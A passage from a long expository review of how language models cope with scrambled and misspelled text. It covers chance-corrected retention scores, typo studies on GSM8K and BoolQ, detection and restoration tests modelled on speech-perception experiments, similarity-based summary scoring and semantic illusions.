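A model can also still score well on damaged text because it never used what the damage destroyed. The clearest examples come from studies of word order, which Cao and colleagues cite as the closest precedents for their own work. Koustuv Sinha and colleagues (2021), among others, shuffled the words in sentences and found that language models often still did well on tasks such as natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The shuffling had destroyed the grammar, so the models could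 not have been relying much on grammar to do these tasks.

High retention is a bad sign when words are shuffled. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, but a reader who treats them as equivalent has not understood them. If a model's answers don't change when the words are shuffled, it may have worked out the original order, or it may ignore order even in intact sentences, and the retention ratio is the same either way.

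A random-letter baseline would not show whether a model uses word order either. Random letters remove the words as well as their order, so a model that uses the words but ignores their order will still score above the baseline. Researchers need questions whose correct answer changes when the word order does. They also disagree about how far these models ignored word order. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2022) titled their reply *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*.

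The same ambiguity affects tests with scrambled letters, but less. The few words that a yes/no answer depends on may be short enough to stay intact. The random-letter floor partly controls for this, because the same short words and digits stay intact in both versions. But it can't show whether the model recovered the whole passage or just the one phrase it needed.

### Typing errors and newer models

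Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and from damage that nobody would produce by accident. Research on typing errors is closer to ordinary use. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that searches for the most harmful typo by trying different errors in the important words of a question. Changing one character reduced the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6% on GSM8K. That is close to a worst case, because the program selected the typo for the harm it did.

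In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied random errors in 5% to 30% of the words in each question. In each damaged word, they either changed one character to a neighbouring key on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped two adjacent characters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question without damaging its words. They tested four open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B) on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The sets were BoolQ and GSM8K, along with PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of the physical world with two choices per question, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

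The fillers had almost no effect, but both kinds of typo reduced accuracy on every set. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 56.9% when 10% of the words contained swaps. Zhu and colleagues concluded that multi-step mathematics is the most vulnerable task and that BoolQ is comparatively robust, much as Yu and colleagues had found.

Comparing their scores with the chance floors tests this conclusion. The figures below are for swapped characters and use the four models' average score.

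| Question set | Chance floor | Intact score | Retention, 10% of words damaged | Corrected | Retention, 30% of words damaged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62% | 86% | 92% | 70% | 72% | 1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 80% | 80% | 45% | 63% | 1% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 62% | 76% | 59% | 48% | 13% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 69% | 65% | 65% | 16% | 16% |

Without the correction, GSM8K ranks last at both levels of damage. With it, PIQA is the most vulnerable at 10% damage. At 30%, the models do no better than guessing on BoolQ and PIQA, and they retain the most performance on GSM8K.

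The BoolQ figures are the least certain. With neighbouring-key errors in 30% of the words, three of the four models scored below 62%, so they can't have been answering "yes" every time they were stuck. With a floor of 50%, corrected retention on BoolQ would be 80% at the lower level of damage and 34% at the higher one, and BoolQ would again look like the most robust set. A random-letter version of the questions, like Cao and colleagues', would show which floor is right. The comparison of GSM8K with PIQA and HellaSwag doesn't depend on the choice of floor, and it doesn't support the idea that mathematics is affected most.

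### Why damage to numbers matters

Zhu and colleagues also looked at which errors caused a model to fail GSM8K problems it had solved intact. The model failed 77% of these problems when a swap had altered a number, compared with 33% when no number had changed. Once they accounted for altered numbers, the proportion of damaged text no longer predicted failure.

Because chance had determined which words were damaged, a follow-up experiment controlled where the damage fell. It used problems that contain an irrelevant sentence, and damaged either the part that mattered for the answer or an equal length of the irrelevant part. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the relevant part was damaged and by 2.5 points when the irrelevant part was, a drop not clearly different from zero.

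Zhu and colleagues argue that damage is harmful when it affects information the model can't get from anywhere else. A word problem usually states each quantity once, while the sense of a misspelled word is often clear from the words around it. This fits the evidence better than the claim that logical tasks are especially fragile. It also means that part of the loss on GSM8K occurred because the correct number was no longer in the question, not because the model failed to read it. If Yu and colleagues also scrambled digits, the same applies to the low retention they found on GSM8K. The 33% failure rate on problems with intact numbers is better evidence that typos interfere with how a model handles words.

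The importance of numbers may also explain an odd result for more advanced models. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.4 (2026) on text with typos in 10% of the words. They ran GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Average of four sets, intact | Neighbouring-key errors | Swaps | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
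| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 85% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 96% | 73% |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 15 points on GSM8K when one word in ten had a swap. In 2023, GPT-4 had lost less than three points on AQuA-RAT when every word was thoroughly scrambled. A plausible explanation is that Cao and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, protected the digits, while Zhu and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, did not. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at reading misspelled words.

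Zhu and colleagues also concluded that reasoning makes the losses from damaged text worse, since GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it. The evidence for this is weaker, because they used only 100 questions per set for these models and some scores rose on damaged text, which is hard to explain except by chance. For example, GPT-5.4 without reasoning did three points better on HellaSwag after swaps. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K problems directly and scored 42% on intact problems and 50% on problems with neighbouring-key errors. On average, GPT-5.4 lost about five points more with reasoning than without it for neighbouring-key errors and about four more for swaps, so chance could account for much of the difference.

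Zhu and colleagues tested whether correcting the text first would help, by having Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the damaged questions before they were answered. On GSM8K, this recovered half of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors but none of the accuracy lost to swaps. On BoolQ, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, which they attribute to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't be the whole explanation, because answering "yes" or "no" at random would get about half of the questions right. Many of the replies were probably not usable answers. When a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did the rewriting, it recovered all the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ, but none of that lost to swaps there or to either kind of error on GSM8K.

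## Perception: detecting damage and restoring the text

A wrong answer on a completion test does not show whether the model misread a word or read it correctly and then made a mistake. Perception tests are meant to distinguish these cases by asking the model about the text itself, but the same reply can still come about in several ways. A model that writes out a jumbled sentence correctly may have worked out each word from its letters, guessed some words from the others, or seen the sentence in training.

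### Why one test is not enough

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. In 1956, Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen argued that perception is a process between a stimulus and a response, and that no single response defines it. They recommended converging operations, which are several tests chosen so that an alternative explanation for one result cannot also explain the others. According to a history by Grace, discussed in *Operationism again*, many psychologists of the time had believed that one measuring procedure was enough to define a concept, and the 1956 paper helped change that view.

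In experiments on taboo words, people seemed to need a longer look to name a taboo word than an ordinary one. They may have been slower to perceive the word, which psychologists called perceptual defence, or they may have seen it and been reluctant to say it. One way to find out is to have people say an ordinary word whenever a taboo word appears, and a taboo word whenever an ordinary one appears. The cause is probably perception if they need the longer look when they see a taboo word, and reluctance if they need it when they have to say one. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, discussed several attempts to separate the two explanations.

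The approach is especially useful when the subject can't describe what it perceives. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990) applied it to babies' perception of how people and animals move in *Converging operations revisited*. They recommend testing competing interpretations of a baby's behaviour until only one plausible one remains. A language model can describe its input, but that description also needs checking against its other responses.

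The two most direct tests of how a reader perceives damaged text are to ask whether it is damaged (detection) and to ask for the original (restoration). A reader can pass either test and fail the other. Anyone can see that a line of random letters is not normal English without knowing the original. Rawlinson's rapid reader apparently restored most of a muddled page without detecting that the words were jumbled.

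### Hearing a sound that is missing

Experiments on speech give better evidence that people can restore something without noticing the damage. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, Warren (1970) cut the first "s" of "legislatures" out of a recorded sentence, along with parts of the neighbouring sounds that might have hinted at it. He filled the 120-millisecond gap with a cough. Twenty students listened to the recording, marked the position of the cough on a typed copy of the sentence, and said whether it had completely replaced any sounds.

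Nineteen of the 20 students said that nothing was missing, and the other named the wrong sound as missing. None marked the cough in the right place, and half put it outside the word "legislatures". Even colleagues who knew what Warren had done heard the "s" as distinctly as the sounds that were there. A musical tone in place of the cough had the same effect on another 20 students. But when Warren left the gap silent, listeners noticed it and knew where it was.

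Context can determine which sound people hear. In an unpublished study that Warren describes, a cough came just before "ite", so the word could have been "kite" or "bite", among others. When the rest of the sentence needed a verb for what snarling dogs do, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight".

If Warren had only asked his students to write down the sentence, they would probably have got "legislatures" right, and he would not have learned that they had missed the damage. But because every recording he asked about had a sound missing, he could not tell listeners who really heard the "s" from those who tended to say that nothing was missing.

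In 1981, Arthur Samuel used a design that avoids this problem. He prepared two versions of each word, one with noise in place of a speech sound and one with noise added over that sound. Listeners had to say which version they had heard. A listener who fully restores the missing sound hears both versions as an intact word with noise, so the harder it is to tell them apart, the stronger the restoration.

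### Separating sensitivity from bias

Researchers can score an experiment like Samuel's with signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on uncertain evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, accuracy depends on both how well someone can tell the two cases apart (sensitivity) and how readily they give one answer instead of the other (response bias).

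To measure a model's sensitivity to damage, researchers need to show it both damaged and intact texts. They then calculate two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of damaged texts that the model calls damaged, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of intact texts that it calls damaged. The usual measure of sensitivity, d-prime, is:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about −1 for 16% and about 2.1 for 98%. The table shows three imaginary models, each tested on 100 damaged and 100 intact texts.

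| Model | Damaged texts it calls damaged | Intact texts it calls damaged | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1 − (−1) = 2.0 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 − 0 = 2.1 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 |

Models A and B are about equally good at telling damaged text from intact text, though B is less accurate because it calls so many intact texts damaged. Model C can't distinguish the two kinds of text at all. But if the researchers had used only damaged texts, C would have scored 90%, higher than A's 84%.

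The measure of bias is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. It is 0 for A and about −1 for B, where a negative number means that the model tends to answer "damaged". Witt points out that tutorials on signal detection often treat this score as a measure of strategy, although it describes only a pattern in the responses, not its cause. Model B might favor "damaged" because it learned in training to look for faults, because the wording of the question suggested that there were some, or because it registers some intact words as misspelled.

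### Testing whether a model notices damage

The simplest detection test uses intact and jumbled versions of the same sentences. The researcher shows a language model each version in a new conversation and asks whether any words are misspelled.

A researcher could also adapt Samuel's design by adding a symbol to a word, as in "legi#slatures", or replacing a letter with one, as in "legi#latures". The model then has to say whether a letter is missing. If it can't tell the two versions apart, it may be restoring the word and overlooking the gap, as Warren's listeners did. But it may also be bad at spelling, since it receives tokens instead of letters. To help separate these explanations, the researcher could test both real and made-up words, showing an intact copy of each word before one of its two versions with a symbol. A model that overlooks gaps only in real words is probably restoring them,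 while one that overlooks gaps in both kinds probably has trouble with letters in general.

Neither of the main studies of scrambled text includes a detection test. Yu and colleagues instructed the model to correct the scrambled letters in each word in their restoration task, Rectify. Cao and colleagues also told the models that the sentence contained scrambled words. A model could therefore do well on both tasks even if it would not have detected the damage without being told.

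There are some clues in the replies to their completion tests, where the prompt did not mention any damage. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scrambled problem about machines that make yo-yos, after several worked examples with normal spelling. GPT-4 began its answer by offering to rewrite the question "with the words unscrambled", and did so correctly. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini remarked that "rotcod" is "doctor" spelled backward. (They print this reply under a question about a man on a catwalk, but it must belong to another question in the set, about where a doctor works slowly.)

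A third reply is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was asked how many water bottles were left in a box that had started with "rfuo zneod", or four dozen. It started with 4 bottles instead of 48 and calculated that the players had taken 33. It then called the problem "not feasible as described" and answered 0. GPT-4o detected an inconsistency but attributed it to the problem rather than to its own misreading of the scrambled words.

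These replies show that models sometimes notice damage that nobody has pointed out to them, but not how often. Most of the other printed replies answer the question without commenting on the spelling. However, Yu and colleagues had told the models to give their reasoning and answer "without any other information", so a model that noticed the damage might not have mentioned it.

### Measuring how much of a sentence a model restores

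Cao and colleagues gave models 418 scrambled sentences from 2023 news stories and asked for the originals. They scored the results by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Swapping two neighbouring letters therefore counts as two changes.

A long sentence contains more scrambled letters than a short one, so Cao and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, the share of the damage that the model had removed:

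recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) ÷ distance before

"Distance before" is the edit distance between the original and the scrambled text, and "distance after" is the edit distance between the original and the model's version. The paper's formula has the two distances in the numerator the wrong way round, which would give every successful restoration a negative score, but the reported results have the correct sign.

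For example, one of their sentences begins "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters", which they scrambled to "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". Restoring the original takes 13 changes: two for "Jon", four for "Rahm", two each for "won" and "the", and three for "Masters". The table shows how several possible replies would score if this were the whole sentence.

| Model's version | Distance from the original | Recovery rate |
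|---|---|---|
| Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters | 0 | 100% |
| Jon Rahm won the 2022 Masters | 1 | 92% |
| Jon Rahm own the 2023 Masters | 2 | 85% |
| Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament | 11 | 15% |
| oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs | 13 | 0% |

The recovery rate measures spelling rather than meaning. Getting the year wrong lowers it by 8 percentage points, while adding the harmless word "Tournament" lowers it by 85. A model that adds a long explanation can even get a negative score, because its reply differs more from the original than the scrambled sentence did.

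The next table gives the recovery rates for the five strongest models, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | All letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 70% | 19% |
| Falcon-180b | 83% | 58% | Below 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | 42% | Below 0 |

When Cao and colleagues shuffled all the letters, the average sentence was about 135 changes away from the original. GPT-4 reduced this to between five and six, but Llama-2-70b's versions were about 181 changes away, farther from the original than the scrambled sentences it was given.

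Some of the low scores probably reflect difficulty with the task rather than with the words. Three worked examples raised text-davinci-003's recovery rate on fully shuffled words from 19% to 37%, and Falcon-180b's from below zero to 13%. ByT5-xxl, which reads text byte by byte, scored below zero in every condition. Direct access to the letters is evidently not enough if a model can't follow the instruction or make use of the letters.

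GPT-4's recovery rate was slightly lower, at 94%, when only 20% of the words were scrambled. It made fewer errors on these sentences, leaving an average of 1.7 changes, but there was much less damage to repair, so each error lowered the score more.

### Which letters matter

Yu and colleagues used the text of GSM8K mathematics problems for their Rectify task. They report accuracy, defined as an exact match with the correct answer, but don't specify whether they matched whole problems or single words. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, six of which are in the table.

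| Model | Last two letters swapped | First two letters swapped | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96.1% | 93.9% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.2% | 92.9% | 85.9% | 39.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.9% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 68.3% | 80.7% |
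| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |

These scores are not comparable with Cao and colleagues' recovery rates, and the two studies also damaged the text differently. In Yu and colleagues' examples of fully shuffled text, words of up to three letters stay intact, so "the", "is" and "for" still provide clues to the sentence's structure. Cao and colleagues scrambled these short words too.

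Shuffling a word's letters destroys information, because different words can have the same letters, whereas anyone who notices that a word is reversed can read it from right to left. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did better on reversed words than on shuffled ones, as expected if they had found the pattern. The other models did worse on reversed words than on shuffled ones, so they probably had not found the pattern or could not apply it.

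Like human readers, the smaller models were worse at repairing a swap at the beginning of a word than one at the end. Cao and colleagues tested this more carefully. They kept two letters of each longer word in place, shuffled the rest, and varied which two they kept. The models restored the most when the first and last letters stayed in place, followed by the first and a random letter, the last and a random letter, and two random letters. Every version damaged the same words and kept the same number of letters in place, so the differences must come from the letters' positions. These differences were larger for weaker models.

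Cao and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to restore scrambled text from ordinary typos. They gave three copies of Llama-2-13b extra training on Wikipedia articles. One was trained on articles with the letters in words randomly shuffled, another on articles with neighbouring letters swapped, as in real typos, and the third on normal text. Training on normal text made little difference to restoration. When the first and last letters of words stayed in place, the copy trained on typos did about as well as the one trained on shuffled letters. Cao and colleagues suggest that the many typos in internet training data are one possible source of GPT-4's ability, but they could not check because OpenAI has not released the model or its training data.

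### Jumbles with more than one solution

A scrambled sentence can have many correct restorations, although restoration tests are usually designed as if there were only one. An example found by Clive Tooth, included on the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's page about the Cambridge email, is "The sprehas had ponits and patles." It could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, that the shapers had points and pleats, or that the seraphs had pintos and petals. Tooth found five possible words for each jumble, including rare ones such as "potins" (copper alloys), which gives 125 possible readings.

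When a jumbled word could be either "sherpas" or "seraphs", no reader can know which one the writer started from. If the answer key contains only "sherpas", a model that answers "seraphs" will lose marks for a reading that fits the letters equally well. A fairer method would accept any real word that uses exactly the letters of the jumble. The best reply would also mention that there are other solutions, but a model gets no credit for this under either recovery rate or exact matching.

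*Typoglycemia under the Hood* measured how often rearranging the letters of an English word can produce another word. It counted about 1.09 million different words in the British National Corpus, treating anything between two spaces as a word. If the first and last letters stay in place, 1,372 of these words (0.12%) can be rearranged into another word. If all the letters can move, the number rises to 13,904 (1.27%).

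These percentages understate the problem because many of the ambiguous words are very common, such as "from" and "form", "there" and "three", and "how" and "who". The corpus contains roughly 100 million words. Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences, or one word in 40, when the first and last letters stay in place. When every letter is shuffled, it gives about 36 million, or more than one word in three. Some of the alternatives are implausible, however. For example, "woh" counts as an alternative to "who" because the string appears in the corpus.

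Context is usually enough to identify the original word. The study hid each ambiguous word in its original sentence and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the candidates. BERT gave the correct word the highest probability about 97% of the time under both kinds of scrambling. It was nearly perfect on "from" and "form" but did worse than guessing on some rarer pairs. When the correct word was "spectre", for example, BERT ranked it above "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

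Even a success rate of 97% leaves quite a few errors in fully scrambled text. A 25-word sentence would contain about nine ambiguous words. If a model chose each one correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right in only about three-quarters of sentences. BERT also had the advantage that the rest of the sentence was intact, whereas in a fully scrambled sentence the surrounding words need restoring too.

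In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a news item about baby formula, GPT-4 correctly restored "lclera" as "recall", although "caller" and "cellar" have the same letters. Like the listeners who heard dogs "bite", it produced the word that suited the sentence. But if the writer had meant "cellar", the same reliance on context would have led to a mistake.

### Sentences a model may know by heart

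A model that has memorised a sentence can restore it after recognising only a few words. The Cambridge email is therefore a poor test, since both the jumbled and the corrected versions are widely available online. The sentence about the sherpas is little better, because the page that contains it also lists the solutions.

Yu and colleagues' Rectify task is more exposed to this risk than Cao and colleagues' recent news stories, because the GSM8K problems it uses have been public since 2021. Some of the high scores on Rectify could come partly from memory. But memory alone can't explain the results, because a model reciting the problems would do equally well however the letters had moved, and most of the models did much worse when all the letters were shuffled.

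Researchers can also check for recitation by changing a sentence before they scramble it. For example, they might alter the Cambridge email to say that only the second and fourth letters matter. A model that reads the scrambled words should restore this altered claim. If it writes that the first and last letters matter, it is reciting the original from its training data.

### Correcting text that should stay the same

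Sometimes readers need to see the errors in a text. An editor quoting a historical letter has to keep its spelling, and a teacher marking an essay needs to see the pupil's mistakes. A model that silently corrects such a text has failed at the task, even if every word it writes is the one the author intended.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o made unrequested changes while restoring a fully scrambled passage of more than a hundred words about franchising. Most of its version was accurate, but the original said, "It is an assumption that small business are just franchisees", and GPT-4o wrote that it was "a misconception that small businesses are just franchises". The scrambled form of "assumption" was "pusostmina", which can't be "misconception" because it has no "c" or "e".

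GPT-4o had therefore replaced a word with one that suited the argument better, since the writer goes on to say what "the truth" is. It had also corrected the writer's grammar, making "business" plural and changing "in UK" to "in the UK". The result reads better than the original but is less faithful to it. These edits involve so few characters that they barely affect a score based on edit distance, but comparing the letters of each restored word with those of the jumble would reveal them.

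A copying test could measure this tendency separately. The researcher gives the model text with a few typos, asks for an exact copy, and counts the typos the model corrects. In a new conversation, the researcher asks the same model whether the text contains any errors. If the model finds a typo that it corrected when copying, it can detect the damage and the fault lies in how it copies. If it can't find the typo, its behaviour is closer to that of Warren's listeners, who heard the whole word and could not tell that part of it was missing.

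## Comprehension: showing that the meaning was used

Passing a comprehension test requires a model to use the meaning of its input, but restoring a damaged text does not. A typist can correct the spelling in a contract without understanding its terms, and unscrambling jumbled words may take even less understanding. When the first and last letters stay in place, most jumbled words have only one solution, so a program that looked up each one in a word list could restore nearly the whole text without tracking who did what to whom.

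A model can complete a task without comprehension if it can answer the question without the text. A chance floor shows how often this happens across a set of questions, but not whether a particular answer came from the passage. A comprehension test has to use questions that the model can answer only from the passage, such as what an invented person did next.

### Summaries and translations

Yu and colleagues asked their eight models to summarise scrambled passages from BoolQ and to translate them into Chinese. Unlike the prompt for their restoration task, these prompts did not mention that the text was damaged.

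They scored the replies with an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists, *a* and *b*, are:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical lists score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

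Each reply to a damaged passage was scored against a reply to the intact passage, apparently from the same model. The score therefore shows how much the damage changed the reply, not how good the reply was. A model that wrote the same poor summary both times would score 1. The table gives the results for six of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Summary, inner letters shuffled | Summary, all letters shuffled | Summary, words reversed | Translation, inner letters shuffled | Translation, all letters shuffled | Translation, words reversed |
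|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.777 | 0.421 | 0.119 | 0.367 | 0.229 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.859 | 0.633 | 0.218 | 0.823 | 0.489 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.869 | 0.684 | 0.274 | 0.832 | 0.612 | 0.321 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.867 | 0.687 | 0.463 | 0.827 | 0.569 | 0.299 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.881 | 0.695 | 0.772 | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.783 | 0.872 |

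GPT-4o's summaries hardly changed when the letters of each word in a passage were reversed. It scored 0.936, compared with 0.946 when only the last two letters of each word were swapped. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.218 on the same reversed passages.

Translations mostly scored lower than summaries. The models may have lost details, which would hurt translations more because a summary can leave out a sentence that the model couldn't read. But translation also requires good Chinese. Gemma-2-2B's summaries of passages with shuffled inner letters scored 0.777 and its translations only 0.367, so much of its trouble with translation was probably with Chinese rather than the scrambled English.

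A model can also write a good summary of a passage it only partly understood. In one of the printed examples, Gemma-2-2B summarised a passage about charity shops in which most words were missing a letter. The summary is accurate, but its first sentence is the passage's first sentence put into the plural, and much of the rest keeps the original wording. The model could have produced it by restoring the text and leaving parts out. A model that made out little more than "charity shop" could also have written some of it from general knowledge. Readers can't check the translations in the same way, because the example under the translation heading is another English summary.

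### What the similarity score misses

Yu and colleagues also compared the damaged BoolQ passages directly with the originals. Passages with all the words in each sentence shuffled scored 0.965, higher than any model's summaries, although the two comparisons are of different kinds. Even passages with every word spelled backwards scored 0.863. A text that few people could follow can therefore score high on this scale.

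A score that falls so little when the words change places can hardly distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Dropping one "not" from a summary, or writing 610 for 601, could make the summary false but would probably affect the score even less. Low scores are ambiguous too. Gemma-2-9B's 0.218 means its replies to reversed passages had little in common with its replies to intact ones. The model may have invented summaries, produced nonsense or, most usefully, said that it couldn't read the text.

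Questions about the content are a better check. Suppose a passage reads: "The council did not close the bridge. It closed the tunnel for nine days, after an engineer warned the mayor." A second version says that the council did not close the tunnel but closed the bridge for six days, after the mayor warned an engineer. The researcher scrambles both, shows each in a new conversation, and asks what the council closed, for how long, and who gave the warning. The two versions share almost all their words, so a model that has only picked up the topic can't tell which answers fit which version.

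The model should get credit only if it answers a question correctly for both versions. When a question has two possible answers, random guessing earns credit a quarter of the time, and a model that always gives the same answer earns none. To test a summary, the researcher can ask the same questions of a second reader who sees only the summary. A summary may reasonably omit the number of days, so "it doesn't say" should be counted separately from a wrong answer.

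### How much people take in

People often miss part of a text's meaning even when its spelling is perfect. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson published a study of the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, later published in *Psychological Science*, describes a related effect. It used questions like one about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted such questions as valid, even though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

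Errors like this are called semantic illusions. People who make them have used some of the meaning, since "two" is a sensible answer to a question about animals and the Ark, but they have not checked that every part of the question fits.

Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro (2002) describe such reading as "good enough". They argue that people often work out only part of a sentence's meaning and can get it wrong. For example, some people who read "the dog was bitten by the man" think the dog bit the man, because dogs usually do the biting. Yu and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that scrambling hampers people's comprehension, but it deals with normally spelled sentences. Its findings mean that full comprehension is the wrong baseline for people, even when the text is undamaged.

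Language models also answer questions about a sentence more accurately when the sentence is plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models that did not reason at length before answering. On questions of the form "What did X do?", they got 78.8% right for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. On "Who did Y to X?", they got 74.6% and 59.5%. When they only had to count the people or things in a sentence, the gap was five percentage points.

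Good scores on plausible sentences may therefore overstate how closely a model has followed the grammar. With scrambled text, a model that has recovered "dog", "bit" and "postman" can guess that the dog bit the postman. A sentence in which the postman bites the dog is a better test, because that guess would be wrong.

### Semantic illusions in language models

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested OpenAI's models on semantic illusions, and they later extended the study to GPT-4. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 50 new questions, so that the models could not simply repeat a published answer. One question was which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The tempting reply is Antoni Gaudí, but the question has a false premise because the church is in Barcelona.

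A model might give the tempting reply because it has wrongly learned that the church is in Madrid, rather than because it read the question shallowly. Whenever a model gave that reply, the researchers therefore started a new session and asked where the church was. They counted the reply as an illusion only if the model answered correctly.

Early models mostly gave replies that were irrelevant or showed ignorance. The later text-davinci-003 gave the tempting reply to 72% of the illusions and caught the error in 18%. ChatGPT-3.5 caught the error in 74% and GPT-4 in 88%. People caught it in 26% and gave the tempting reply in 64%. The researchers don't describe asking people a follow-up question, so the 64% may include replies from people who didn't know the relevant fact.

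text-davinci-003 could do better than its first score suggests. When the prompt added "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions", it caught 54% of the errors instead of 18%. With ten or more solved examples before the question, it caught over 64%.

These improvements may not all come from closer reading. Each of the 50 questions and each example contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how many false alarms each prompt would cause on valid questions.

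A model might also register an error and answer anyway. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski point out that letting small mistakes pass can keep a conversation flowing. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) made this less likely by telling ChatGPT and another model, Vicuna, that some questions had something wrong with them, and to answer "wrong" to those. One such question called Snoopy a cat. But these instructions also prompt the model to look for errors it might otherwise have missed.

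*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that the early models that answered "two" were matching the Moses question to a familiar pattern without checking its parts. It also urges caution about isolated failures, since the same mistake in a person doesn't show that they can't understand language.

Newer models still make errors on related questions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) looked at politics, where a question can treat a false claim as already agreed. *BrainBench*, from March 2026, contains many kinds of trick questions. In the category for questions that exploit a default assumption, GPT-4o-mini got 7% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus, with extended reasoning, got 87%.

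On its questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 73%, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored lowest, at 47%. The published scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on few answers, perhaps only 15. If so, the two models differ by four answers, too few to conclude that the newer model is worse at these questions.

### Taking the information away

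To check whether a model's correct answer depended on the passage it read, a researcher can remove the relevant information and ask again. Cao and colleagues did this by filling their news passages with random letters.

The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports a Stanford University study of models that accept pictures as well as text, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the pictures were removed entirely, the models still described details of them. They also achieved 70% to 80% of their usual results on common image benchmarks, so most of their usual performance evidently didn't depend on seeing the pictures.

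Contradicting the information is often more revealing than removing it, because a model that uses the text should then give a particular new answer. In the news passage about Jon Rahm's victory in the 2023 Masters, the researcher changes the winner to Scottie Scheffler, scrambles the text, and asks who won according to the passage. If the model answers "Scheffler", it has used the passage. "Rahm" suggests that it relied on its training data, and "Woods" suggests a guess. If the researcher had only removed the name, "Rahm" could have come from training data or luck.

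### The dispute over Centaur

Researchers have used both kinds of control on Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts from 160 experiments. The collection contains over ten million decisions, according to *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an article from Binz and Schulz's institute, Helmholtz Munich.

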